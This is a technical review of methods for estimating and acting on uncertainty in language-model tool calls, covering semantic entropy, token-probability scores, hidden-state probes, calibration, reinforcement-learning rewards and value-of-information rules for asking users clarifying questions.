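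Semantic entropy works less well on tool calls than on ordinary questions because a tool call leaves the model much less freedom. The tool list fixes the names and the format, so the average token had a probability of 0.97, against 0.71 on a set of general-knowledge questions. Ten samples fell into 3.4 groups on average instead of 6.4. In one request about French history and the value of two Rodin sculptures, Qwen2.5 7B added `year=1882` to its last call, although the sculpture tool has no such parameter. All ten samples repeated the mistake, so sampling did not reveal it, but the token `year` had a visibly lower probability than most of its neighbours.

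Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) found the same order in longer tasks in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* They tested three models with 7 to 14 billion weights on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Without any attack, the average log-probability of the call's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80, while agreement among four outputs had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70. This comparison probably overstates the token score's advantage, because Bhandari and Lingthep used four outputs, three of them generated at temperature 0.7, and Ye and colleagues found that sampling did worse with fewer samples and at a lower temperature.

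A score with an AUROC of 0.78 is useful but far from safe to rely on. Ye and colleagues calculated that holding back the 30% of calls with the worst scores, using a refined version of G-NLL, raised accuracy on the remaining Parallel-Multiple calls from 79% to 86%. For 200 requests, that means holding back 60, of which roughly 22 were wrong and 38 were right, and letting about 20 wrong ones through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong call does.

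### Two calls that differ only in their text

Suppose the airline's agent has a tool called `search_flights`, and a customer wants to fly from New York to San Francisco. Ten samples might contain these three calls:

```python
search_flights(origin="JFK", destination="SFO")   # 5 samples
search_flights(destination="SFO", origin="JFK")   # 3 samples
search_flights(origin="SFO", destination="JFK")   # 2 samples
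```

The first two calls run the same search, because the order of named arguments makes no difference. The third searches for flights in the wrong direction. Comparing the calls as strings gives three groups with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an entropy of 1.03 (using natural logarithms, and counting samples instead of weighting them by probability). Comparing their syntax trees merges the first two groups, giving shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.50. The real disagreement is about direction, but the string comparison also counts differences in argument order, which roughly doubles the entropy.

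Ye and colleagues made two changes to adapt existing scores to tool calls. The first, grouping by syntax tree, raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.72 to 0.74 on the four answerable sets combined. The improvement was fairly consistent across task sets but was statistically significant only on Parallel.

The original grouping method, which checks whether two answers imply each other, did badly here. For Qwen2.5 7B it scored only 0.60, against 0.75 for plain string matching. The first and third calls above suggest why. They contain the same words in nearly the same places, so a model trained to compare the meaning of sentences may well miss that they are for opposite journeys.

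Comparing syntax trees doesn't catch every equivalence either. The triangle tool in BFCL has an optional `unit` parameter whose default is "units". A call that includes `unit="units"` does the same thing as one that omits it, but the two have different arguments and so go in different groups.

### Leaving out the punctuation

G-NLL adds up the model's uncertainty about every token, including tokens that can't make the call wrong. In the sculpture example, the model was unsure whether to open a list with a double or a single quotation mark, and Python accepts both. This kind of uncertainty can make a correct call score as riskier than a wrong one. Suppose a correct call has a probability of 0.6 for its quotation mark and 0.98 for everything else together, while a wrong call has 1.0 and 0.7. G-NLL is then 0.53 for the correct call and 0.36 for the wrong one. Without the quotation marks, the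 scores are 0.02 and 0.36.

The second change therefore restricts the sum to what Ye and colleagues call semantically meaningful tokens. These tokens determine whether the model calls a tool, which tool it calls, which parameters it fills in, what values it gives them, and how many calls and parameters it writes. Simple rules identify them by the surrounding punctuation. The rules don't use the correct answer, so it can't leak into the score.

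The gain in ranking is doubtful. The average AUROC on the combined set rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but the median change across the eight models was zero, so a few models must account for most of the rise. None of the significance tests found an advantage. Ye and colleagues nonetheless present the method as an improvement, without this qualification, in the abstract they posted on Apple's research site.

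The benefit to calibration is clearer. Ye and colleagues measured it with smooth ECE, a version of expected calibration error that uses a smooth curve instead of bins. Dropping the other tokens cut G-NLL's error from 0.147 to 0.091. The probability of the least certain token had an error of 0.075, which fell to 0.053 when the same tokens were dropped. The average over all tokens was the worst calibrated. It was badly overconfident, as expected when the typical token has a probability of 0.97 and the typical call is right less than 90% of the time.

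If a provider withholds token probabilities, a developer can still measure uncertainty by agreement among samples. With ten samples grouped by syntax tree, the share of samples in the largest group reached an AUROC of 0.74 on the combined set, about the same as semantic entropy.

### Confidence from the middle of the network

Someone who runs an open model can examine its internal layers as well as its output. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) introduces model-internal confidence estimation (MICE), which builds a confidence score from a language model's successive layers. Normally only the last layer's result is turned into tokens, but MICE converts the earlier layers' results too.

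The model first writes its call greedily. At each position $t$ and each earlier layer $i$, MICE takes the vector of activations $\mathbf{h}^{(i)}_{t-1}$ that the layer produced just before that position. It multiplies this by $W_{\text{out}}$, the matrix that the model uses at its last layer to turn activations into scores for tokens, and keeps the highest-scoring token:

$$y^{(i)}_t = \operatorname{argmax}\; \mathbf{h}^{(i)}_{t-1} W_{\text{out}}$$

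This gives one draft of the call per layer. For a question about the chance of rain in Sydney over the next five days, Llama 3 8B's drafts from layers 5 and 15 were gibberish. Layer 25 produced scattered words such as "weather" and "Sydney", and layer 32, the last, produced a complete call to `forecast_weather`. MICE then measures each draft's similarity to the final call with BERTScore, which compares texts using a separate language model's representations. Subramani and colleagues expected a call that formed gradually across the layers to be more trustworthy than one that changed sharply in the last few.

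The similarities and the call's own probability, computed without formatting tokens, go into a small classifier that predicts whether the call is right. Subramani and colleagues tried logistic regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained both on 1,500 calls to 50 tools and tested them on 750 more, using three Llama models with 3 or 8 billion weights. Their answer key came from GPT-3.5. A call counted as right only if it matched the key exactly, so some calls marked wrong may have been harmless variants.

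### When to run the call

Subramani and colleagues judged the scores by the decisions they led to. Running a right call has utility $tp$ and running a wrong one has utility $fp$. Holding back a right call has utility $fn$, and holding back a wrong one has $tn$. If the call is right with probability $p$, running it is better on average when

$$p\,tp + (1-p)\,fp \;>\; p\,fn + (1-p)\,tn$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives a threshold:

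$$p > \tau = \frac{tn - fp}{(tp - fn) + (tn - fp)}$$

The numerator is the benefit of not running a wrong call, and $tp - fn$ is the benefit of running a right one. Suppose $tp = 1$ and holding back is worth 0 whether the call is right or wrong. If a wrong call does as much harm as a right one does good, $fp = -1$ and the threshold is 1/2. If it does nine times as much harm, $fp = -9$ and the threshold is 9/10. When the agent is 80% sure of a call, running it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average in the first case, so the agent should go ahead. In the second case, running it is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 on average, so the agent should hold back.

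The table shows the average utility per request at these two risk levels. An agent that never runs anything scores zero. The histogram method, a simple form of recalibration, sorts calls into 25 bins by raw probability and replaces each probability with the share of training calls in that bin that were right.

| Model | Raw, medium risk | Histogram, medium | MICE forest, medium | Raw, high risk | Histogram, high | MICE forest, high |
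|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.100 | −0.323 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.129 | 0.017 | 0.072 | −0.579 | 0.000 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.209 | 0.000 | 0.071 | −1.528 | 0.000 | 0.013 |

At high risk, the raw probability did worse than never running a call, because too many calls with a probability above 0.9 were wrong. Recalibration removed these losses, mostly by making the agent run fewer calls. The MICE forest significantly beat both recalibration methods at medium risk for all three models, and at high risk for the two larger ones.

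These gains are small compared with what was possible. At a third, low risk level, where the penalty for a wrong call is a ninth of the reward for a right one, five methods tied at 0.356 for Llama 3 8B. Presumably all five ran nearly every call, which would put the model's accuracy at about 42%. An agent that always knew when it was right would then score 0.42 at any risk level. MICE scored about a quarter of that at medium risk and 6% of it at high risk.

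It is also unclear how much the middle layers add. The call's own probability was the most important input to both classifiers. For Llama 3 8B, logistic regression averaged 0.120 across all risk levels with that probability alone and 0.125 with every layer included. The forest made better use of the layers and reached 0.144. But when Subramani and colleagues left one tool out of training and tested on it, MICE did no better than recalibration, and at high risk the forest lost utility on all three models. A developer who adds a new tool would therefore benefit from collecting some labelled calls to it before relying on MICE. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), an overview, presents MICE again on the same dataset, so the method still lacks a test on other data.

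The two papers show that a threshold can work for one agent and fail for another. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the models were right more often on average than the probability of the whole call implied. In Subramani and colleagues' tests, a very similar quantity was far too high. Their models were right much less often than Ye and colleagues' models, on different tools and with a stricter answer key. The threshold of 0.9 follows from the costs alone, but it only works if the agent's calls with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

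### What one number hides

Ye and colleagues' figures for Simple and Multiple seem to give some indication of how the errors behind these results divide between wrong tools and wrong arguments. Simple offers only one tool, so nearly all the uncertainty has to concern the arguments, and G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.77. Multiple offers several tools, and the AUROC was 0.76. If choosing the tool had added many errors that the score couldn't detect, the AUROC for Multiple should have been lower.

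That is only a hint, because the standard error for a typical model was 0.045 on Simple and 0.065 on Multiple, so a single model would need a gap of about 0.15 between the two to rule out chance. AUROC also doesn't measure how often errors occur, so selection errors could be common but as easy to detect as the others.

The requests in Multiple and Simple also differ in more than the number of tools. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran 18 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights on BFCL. Nine of the 18 were more accurate on Multiple than on the Python part of Simple, which is the part that Ye and colleagues used. Having more tools to choose from can't make a request easier, so the requests in Multiple must be easier in some other way. Choosing the right tool is also often easy. In one example, the alternative to a tool for triangles is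 a tool for circles.

Yeats and colleagues also sorted the errors by type, which gives more direct evidence that a score for the whole call is mostly a score for its arguments on this benchmark. For 14 of the 18 models, more than half of the errors were wrong values or values of the wrong type, such as text where the tool expects a number. For Ministral 8B, one of the models that Ye and colleagues tested, these two kinds of error made up 9.2% of all responses, while invented tool or parameter names made up under 0.3%. For watt-tool-70B, the strongest model, the figures were 6.9% and under 0.3%.

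The breakdown has no category for choosing a real but wrong tool, though, and only 200 of the 750 requests offered a choice of tools. An agent with fifty similar tools could have a very different mix of errors. More than half of Ministral's errors also came from the 150 requests in Java and JavaScript, which Ye and colleagues left out.

G-NLL also gives more weight to the arguments, because it sums over tokens and many small uncertainties in a long argument can add up to a high score. Eleven argument tokens with a probability of 0.98 each add 0.22, as much as a single tool-name token with a probability of 0.8. The small uncertainties in the argument are often harmless, but the uncertainty in the tool name may mean that the agent has a one in five chance of choosing another tool.

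A single calibrated probability is enough to decide whether to run or hold a call, provided that the developer sets the penalty for a wrong call separately for each tool, so that `cancel_reservation` has a higher threshold than `get_reservation_details`. Subramani and colleagues used one set of penalties for all 50 tools and acknowledge that this makes for cruder decisions. A single score isn't enough to decide what to do after holding a call, because the right next step depends on whether the uncertainty is about the tool or the arguments.

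For models that write calls as Python code, Ye and colleagues' rules label each meaningful token as part of a tool name, a parameter name or a value before adding everything together. Adding up the tool-name tokens separately from the others would give one score for the tool and another for the arguments, with no extra computation. The rules would need changing for Ministral, which writes calls in another format, because they put its names and values under one label. Separate scores may still not identify errors well. On BFCL, Wu and colleagues found that the log-probability of the tool name alone ranked Gemma 3 4B's wrong calls no better than chance, although none of the four models they tested made more than 61 errors.

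## How can uncertainty about which tool to use be measured?

Tool-selection uncertainty covers two decisions: whether to call a tool at all, and which tool to call. Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent whether she can get a refund on next week's trip. The agent might answer from its written instructions with probability 0.4, call `get_reservation_details` with probability 0.5, or call `search_flights` with probability 0.1. If $D$ is the decision to call or not, the entropy splits in two:

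$$H(T \mid h) = H(D \mid h) + p(\text{call} \mid h)\, H(T \mid h, \text{call})$$

The first term is 0.97 bits and the second is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits. Most of the uncertainty is about whether to look anything up, so clearer tool descriptions would do little to reduce it. Instructing the agent to always check the booking before discussing refunds would reduce it more.

A developer can estimate how likely an agent is to choose each tool by running the same request many times, with fresh reasoning each time, and counting how often it chooses each one. It is harder to work out from these probabilities how likely the agent is to choose the wrong tool.

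### Why spread over tools is not the chance of error

Let $A(h)$ be the set of acceptable choices, which may include making no call. The chance of a wrong choice is the probability that falls outside this set:

$$r(h) = 1 - \sum_{t \in A(h)} p(t \mid h)$$

Entropy takes no account of $A(h)$, so it can be far too high or far too low as a measure of risk.

| Situation | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Chance of a wrong choice |
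|---|---|---|---|
| Two flight-search tools, and either would do | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Two tools, and only one would do | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| No suitable tool on the list | 0.98 on the nearest tool, 0.02 on declining | 0.14 | 0.98 |

When several tools can handle a request equally well, the developer can treat them as one before computing the entropy, much as semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning. But whether two tools are interchangeable depends on the request. For example, a search by date and a search by price may both find a flight to San Francisco, but only the search by price finds the cheapest one.

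A missing tool is a worse problem, because the agent's probabilities must add up to one across the listed tools, even if none is suitable. The least unsuitable tool can then get nearly all the probability. It helps to give the agent explicit options to ask or decline, and to test it on requests that no tool can serve, as the Irrelevance set in BFCL does.

### Calling a tool when the answer is uncertain

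An early method uses the model's uncertainty about its own answer to decide whether to call a tool. In *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024), the model first answers from memory. If its uncertainty is below a threshold, the agent gives that answer. Otherwise it searches Wikipedia or Google and answers again, and if the new answer is still too uncertain, it asks a human.

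For a yes-or-no answer, the uncertainty is the absolute value of the answer token's log-probability, so a "yes" with probability 0.9 scores 0.11 and one with probability 0.6 scores 0.51. Another version samples nine more answers and uses the share that differ from the original as the uncertainty.

To set the threshold for the token-based scores, Han and colleagues collected training questions that the model had answered correctly and chose the value that 90% of those answers scored below. About one in ten questions that the model could answer alone will therefore trigger a search. The researchers used no wrong answers to set the threshold, so it does not limit how often the agent answers without searching when the model is confidently wrong.

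Han and colleagues tested the method on three question-answering datasets with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both now very old. They report higher accuracy and fewer tool calls than ReAct, a standard agent design that alternates reasoning with tool use. They also found that the model's stated confidence was unreliable for deciding when to call a tool.

Their score for longer answers is questionable, though. They rescale the answer's token probabilities to sum to one and then take the entropy. Taken literally, this gives the same score to an answer with two tokens of probability 0.99 each and one with two tokens of probability 0.3 each, since both become 0.5 and 0.5. The score would then depend mostly on the answer's length. It did best on the training data, perhaps because longer answers were more often wrong.

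*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a linear probe on a model's hidden states could detect when a request needed a tool, even when the model failed to act on it. Using the probe's prediction to write the start of the model's reply gave a better trade-off between accuracy and efficiency than prompting alone or making the model reason first. This probe predicts what the model should do, unlike the one Esakkiraja and colleagues trained, which predicted what the model would do.

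An agent that is unsure of its answer doesn't always need a tool. If a customer makes an ambiguous request like "cancel my trip", the agent has to ask the customer what they mean.

### Training the choice among four actions

When2Call, a benchmark that Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara published in 2025, tests whether a model correctly chooses, for each request, whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information, or say that it can't help.

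*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each request (four here), a reward formula scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Zhou and colleagues noticed that rewarding correct decisions made the model more confident in its wrong decisions as well as its right ones, and they proposed a reward called TRUST to prevent this.

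TRUST measures uncertainty by perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity is 1 when the model is certain of every token and rises as the model becomes less certain.

For a request $s$, the margin $m(s)$ is the average perplexity of wrong decisions minus the average perplexity of right ones. A sigmoid function turns it into a coefficient between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward for choosing the right action:

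$$c(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{m(s)}{0.1}\right), \qquad R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + c(s)\,R_{\text{action}}$$

$R_{\text{action}}$ is 3 for the right action, 2 if the model confuses answering with calling a tool or asking with declining, and 1 for any other mistake. $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards valid formatting, and $R_{\text{answer}}$ rewards agreement with the reference response.

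Suppose wrong decisions have an average perplexity of 1.3 and right ones 1.1. Then $m$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 0.88, so the right action earns 2.64 and a bad mistake earns 0.88. If the perplexities are swapped, $c$ is 0.12 and the same two actions earn 0.36 and 0.12.

Zhou and colleagues say the coefficient pushes wrong decisions towards higher uncertainty, but it isn't obvious from the formula why it should. The coefficient only changes how much the choice of action counts relative to format and content, and it makes the choice count least when the model is confidently wrong. It is also the same for every response to a request, so it can't favour better-calibrated responses over the others.

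The results on When2Call are nonetheless good. In the table, ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same reward with $c$ fixed at 1. SAGE, a training-free method, asks the user a question when their answer seems worth more than acting immediately.

| Method, on Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Accuracy (%) | Unsupported tool calls (%) | False direct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.4 | 41.5 | 17.1 |
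| SAGE | 73.4 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 5.7 | 24.8 |
| TRUST | 80.8 | 17.8 | 5.1 |

TRUST raised accuracy by 11.5 points over the original model and 8.4 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, but it made about three times as many unsupported tool calls as ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues add the two error rates together and report that the total fell from 30.5% to 22.9%, although SAGE's total is 8.9%. An airline whose tools can cancel tickets might well prefer either alternative to TRUST, since a false answer is usually easier to correct than a cancelled booking.

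Zhou and colleagues measured how much the perplexities of right and wrong decisions overlapped. The overlap was 34.5% in the original model, 70.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 35.3% after TRUST. TRUST therefore kept the original model's separation between right and wrong decisions but didn't improve it. Their introduction describes the first two figures as the share of decisions that were wrong but confident, which is a different quantity.

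Perplexity is also computed over the whole response, including the arguments of a tool call or the wording of an answer. A decision to call a tool can therefore look more certain than a decision to answer directly, just because calls have a fixed format.

Training on single decisions had mixed effects elsewhere. The overall score on BFCL's fourth version rose from 38.6% to 48.0%. Much of the gain came from one group of simple requests, where the score rose from 38.0% to 89.2%. A larger version of the model, with 8 billion weights, scored 87.6% on that group without the training, so the smaller model's low starting score was probably a formatting problem. On multi-turn conversations, the score fell from 52.0% to 49.6%.

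Zhou and colleagues also applied the reward to whole conversations with Qwen3-8B-Base, adding it at up to two important turns in each. Accuracy on When2Call was 62.3%, compared with 43.8% when the model was rewarded only for task completion and tool execution. The rate of unsupported tool calls was still 49.9%.

### Recalibrating the choice among tools

When2Call treats every tool call as the same action. In *SMARTCAL*, Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024) studied how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 choose among tools when answering questions about obscure people, places and works. One agent design in the study, ART, breaks a question into subtasks and picks a tool for each. On the Entity Questions dataset, the models misused at least one type of tool in over 20% of their reasoning steps on average. Much of this misuse seems to have been using tools unnecessarily, such as generating code to answer a factual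 question.

SMARTCAL tries to improve both an agent's choice of tools and its stated confidence in them. A stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, first judges whether the agent already knows enough to answer and which tools would be useful. The agent then runs on a separate set of questions, stating its confidence in each tool it uses. Shen and colleagues average these figures over each run, sort the runs into bins, and record in a table how often the final answers in each bin were right. If runs with an average confidence of 80% are right half the time, the table matches 80% confidence with 50% accuracy. On new questions, another model uses the table to revise the agent's stated confidence.

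Across three models and three datasets, SMARTCAL reduced the average ECE from 0.264 to 0.207. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points across ART and a simpler design whose only tool is search. Accuracy with ART improved most for GPT-4 on Entity Questions, from 44.8% to 63.5%.

A test on another dataset, Mintaka, suggests that the two improvements have different causes. Using only the confidence table cut GPT-4's ECE from 0.245 to 0.126 but left its accuracy at 57.6%. Using only the advice about tools raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points across three models, or about four of the 151 test questions.

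These figures don't measure calibration of tool selection, because Shen and colleagues score confidence in the tool against the accuracy of the final answer. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that search is the right tool, and it is, but the search doesn't find the fact. The answer is wrong, so the agent's confidence counts as too high. The finding that over 90% of stated confidence fell in overconfident bins has the same problem. Measuring calibration of tool selection would require labels for whether each tool was suitable.

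A low ECE can also be misleading. GPT-3.5 had by far the lowest ECE in the comparison, 0.010 on the PopQA dataset, because it refused to answer most of the questions. Shen and colleagues recorded a confidence of zero whenever they couldn't find any tool use, and nearly all of these answers were wrong, so the recorded confidence closely matched the accuracy. SMARTCAL raised the model's accuracy from 6% to 13% but also raised its ECE to 0.087.

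In *Uncertainty Calibration for Tool-Using Language Agents*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) recalibrated the model's internal probabilities rather than its stated confidence. Their method, ProbeCal, adjusts these probabilities to reflect how effective a tool is, then uses them to choose among prompts and whole execution paths. Liu and colleagues report consistent improvements over unmodified models. But an execution path includes more than the choice of tool, so better paths don't necessarily mean that tool selection is better calibrated.

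### Detecting wrong calls from hidden states

Healy and colleagues look for signs of error in the model's hidden states while it writes a tool call. They take last-layer activations from the first token of the tool's name, the arguments (averaged over all their tokens), and the closing bracket. A small neural network uses these to estimate the probability that the call is wrong. This adds almost no delay because the model has already computed the activations.

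The tests of the detector covered three open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The calls came from five agents for everyday arithmetic, personal finance, health, sustainability and online shopping. The main reported result is "up to 86.4% accuracy", which needs to be compared with the accuracy of a rule that approves every call. That rule is already fairly accurate because most of the calls were right.

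| Model | Approving every call: accuracy (%) | Classifier: accuracy (%) | Wrong calls caught (%) | Flagged calls that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.7 | 86 | 53 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0 | 73 | 61 | 71 |
| Qwen 7B | 83.4 | 74 | 62 | 34 |

The classifier beat this rule by 10 points for GPT-OSS and 16 for Llama, but was 9 points worse for Qwen. On Qwen it still caught some wrong calls, while the rule catches none, but two out of three of its warnings were false alarms. The results for GPT-OSS and Llama may be too optimistic, because some of the tested calls may have been in the training data. Healy and colleagues' procedure was to reserve 20% of the calls for testing, but these results cover all 2,411 calls collected per model.

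Healy and colleagues also compared the classifier with agreement among three repeated calls, which had an accuracy of about 94% to 95%. Agreement caught more of the wrong calls for GPT-OSS (79% against 53%) and Llama (73% against 61%), while the classifier caught more for Qwen (62% against 45%). Healy and colleagues say that the classifier catches more errors, but the figure they use for it is an average over right and wrong calls. The two methods were probably not tested on the same mix of calls. If agreement missed 27% of Llama's 1,036 wrong calls, its accuracy on the full set could be at most 88.5%, but the reported accuracy is 93.5%.

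This result wouldn't isolate tool selection even if it were more reliable. Healy and colleagues define five types of error: a tool that doesn't exist, an unsuitable tool, invalid arguments, missing arguments, and bypassing the tool. But they label each call only by whether it matched the reference, and they give no results by type. They say in the abstract that the method is particularly good at detecting bad arguments and inappropriate tools, but their results don't separate the two. It is also unclear how the method could detect a bypassed tool, because there would be no tool name, arguments or closing bracket to read.

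The classifier may use little information specific to the tool. Healy and colleagues tried ten ways of summarising Qwen's last layer, including an average over all tokens and the last token alone, and all ten gave an AUROC between 0.716 and 0.721. This would make sense if the classifier were mostly detecting difficult requests. None of the ten used the tool's name alone. A better test of selection would be to train a classifier on the activations at the name, with labels for whether the tool was acceptable, and check that it did not flag calls with the right tool but wrong arguments. Like Healy and colleagues, Subramani and colleagues used a single label for the whole call in MICE.

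### Why an error flag does not identify the correction

Even with a perfect detector, the developer would still have to decide what the agent should do instead. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) studied this problem on When2Call by editing the activations of open models with 3.8 to 9 billion weights. They took the highest-scoring of four possible actions as the model's decision, then grouped errors by the right action and the action chosen. For each common kind of error, they found a direction in the model's activations that should move the model towards the right action. They used a classifier to decide when to apply each correction.

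With Phi-3.5, the classifier flagged 200 wrong decisions and 93 right ones. The correction fixed 107 of the wrong decisions, changed 46 to a different wrong action and left 47 unchanged. It also made 52 of the 93 right decisions wrong. The net gain of 55 right decisions doesn't reflect the 46 changes from one wrong action to another, or how often the correction made a right decision wrong. Even with the classifier's confidence threshold raised to 0.9, this happened to more than half of the right decisions it flagged.

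Li and Li illustrate the problem with three requests to a flight agent. In each case, the correction replaces a call to `search_flights` with a question to the user. This is right if the user hasn't given a departure city. If the user wants a flight's status and no tool can provide it, the agent should decline, so asking for the flight number is another mistake. If the user has already given all the details needed for a search, the original call was correct and the correction introduces an error.

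The effect of a correction depended on whether it matched the type of error. On Phi-3.5, matching corrections led to 55 more correct decisions. Random changes of the same size led to 14 more, and corrections meant for other types of error led to 17 fewer.

The method doesn't work on every model. For Mistral 7B, the intended corrections gained 12 decisions, while random ones gained 29 on average. Li and Li also tested three models against criteria they had fixed in advance, and only Qwen3-8B passed. Of the 52 wrong decisions that changed, 38 changed to the right action. No right decisions became wrong, but the classifier had triggered on only six right decisions, too few to show that the correction is safe.

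*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) uses prompts instead of edited activations and needs opposite corrections for two kinds of error. If the agent stops when it should have called a tool, the software deletes its last message, adds a record of what the tools have done so far and prompts it to try again. If the agent makes an unwarranted call, the software withdraws the call and instructs it not to use a tool on that turn. Each correction targets test cases where the right kind of action is known. In deployment it isn't known, and a warning that the agent's decision is probably wrong doesn't identify which correction to apply. Neither correction covers cases where the agent is right to call a tool but picks the wrong one and has to choose again.

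## How can uncertainty about the arguments be measured?

Once an agent has chosen a tool, a developer can run the same request several times and see how much each argument varies. An argument may vary for three reasons: the user left something out, the model extracted a value wrongly or invented one, or several values work equally well. The table shows ten samples of one argument for each case.

| Request to the airline's agent | Sampled values | Cause | What would help |
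|---|---|---|---|
| "Find me a flight next Friday" | 6 November (6 samples), 13 November (4) | She could mean either week | Asking her |
| "Find me a flight on 6 November" | 2026-11-06 (6), 2026-06-11 (4) | The model sometimes swaps day and month | Checking the request again |
| "Find me a flight from New York" | "New York" (6), "NYC" (4) | The tool accepts both | Nothing |

The entropy is 0.97 bits in all three cases, but only the first two can lead to a wrong booking, and only the first requires asking the customer a question. Asking her to confirm 6 November would also reveal the swapped date, but she has already given that date.

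A developer can look for the cause by adding the missing detail to the request and sampling again. If the variation disappears, the user's omission caused it. If it remains, the developer can run the competing calls on a test copy of the database to see whether they do the same thing.

When a user leaves out information, models often fill it in, which hides the omission. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a 2026 synthesis of agent failures, cites the NoisyToolBench test, in which models tended to make up plausible values instead of asking the user for them. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user wants to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The untrained agent assumes Apple and adds AAPL. When the user later names Zeta Corp, the agent adds that stock too but leaves Apple on the list.

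Extraction errors occur even when the request is clear. In an example from *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a user planning a trip to Mumbai asks for supermarkets there, and the model enters "Maharashtra", the surrounding state, as the city. The benchmark uses a language model as the judge instead of exact matching because "Connaught Place" and "CP, Delhi" can be equivalent, depending on the tool. Comparing syntax trees would count these as different arguments.

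Error taxonomies usually describe the faulty call, not its cause. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), "missing information" means that the model didn't fill in everything the task required. The user may never have supplied the value, or the model may have overlooked it. Asking the user is appropriate only in the first case.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent must book one of the two Fridays, and gives 6 November a probability of 0.6 and 13 November a probability of 0.4. A right booking scores +1 and a wrong one −1. Booking 6 November immediately has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the agent first asks the customer which date she means and she answers, it will book the right one and score 1. Asking therefore raises the expected score by 0.8, minus a penalty for bothering her.

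Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. Let $b(\theta)$ be the agent's probability that the user wants $\theta$, and let $U(\theta,a)$ be the utility of action $a$ in that case. The value of acting now is

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

and the net value of a question $q$ with cost $c$ is

$$\mathrm{NetVoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q,b)\,V(b_y) - V(b) - c$$

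where $b_y$ is the agent's belief after the answer $y$. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is positive.

The value of a question depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. If a correct booking is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, an agent that is 95% sure of the date has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 from acting, and a question that settles the date adds 0.1. If a wrong booking is worth −9 instead, the expected value of acting falls to 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, and the same question adds 0.5. An agent with a fixed confidence threshold would make the same choice in both cases.

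Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, they obtained the agent's beliefs by prompting it for probabilities, and models' stated confidence is often too high. If the agent gives a probability of 0.95 for a date that is right only 60% of the time, the question's estimated value will be 0.1 instead of 0.8, and the agent probably won't ask it.

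### How SAGE-Agent chooses its questions

SAGE-Agent, the training-free method that appeared above as SAGE, applies this idea to tool arguments. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, begin by having a language model write a list of candidate calls, with blanks for the values it can't determine. SAGE-Agent then assigns each parameter $\theta_j$ a certainty that depends on $D_j$, the set of values still possible for it:

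$$p(\theta_j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the candidate gives a value} \\ 1/|D_j| & \text{if it is blank and } D_j \text{ is finite} \\ 0.0001 & \text{if it is blank and } D_j \text{ is unlimited} \end{cases}$$

A blank travel class with three options has a certainty of 1/3, and a blank passport number has a certainty of 0.0001. A candidate's weight is the product of its parameters' certainties, and its belief $\pi_c$ is that weight divided by the total weight of all candidates. The method assumes all tools are equally likely beforehand.

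Suppose there are four complete candidates, which combine the two Fridays with economy or business class. Each has a belief of 0.25. The language model now proposes several questions and lists the parameters that each would settle. To score a question, SAGE-Agent groups the candidates by their values for those parameters and computes what Suri and colleagues call the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

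$$\mathrm{EVPI}(q) = \sum_m \max_{c \in C_m} \pi_c - \max_c \pi_c$$

Each $C_m$ is a group of candidates that the answer wouldn't separate. The EVPI is the expected increase in the chance of picking the right call. Asking for the date leaves two groups, so the EVPI is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. Asking for the date and class together separates all four candidates, so the EVPI is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

A penalty discourages repetition. If $n_a$ is the number of earlier questions about parameter $a$, the score is

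$$\mathrm{Score}(q) = \mathrm{EVPI}(q) - \lambda \sum_{a \in q} n_a$$

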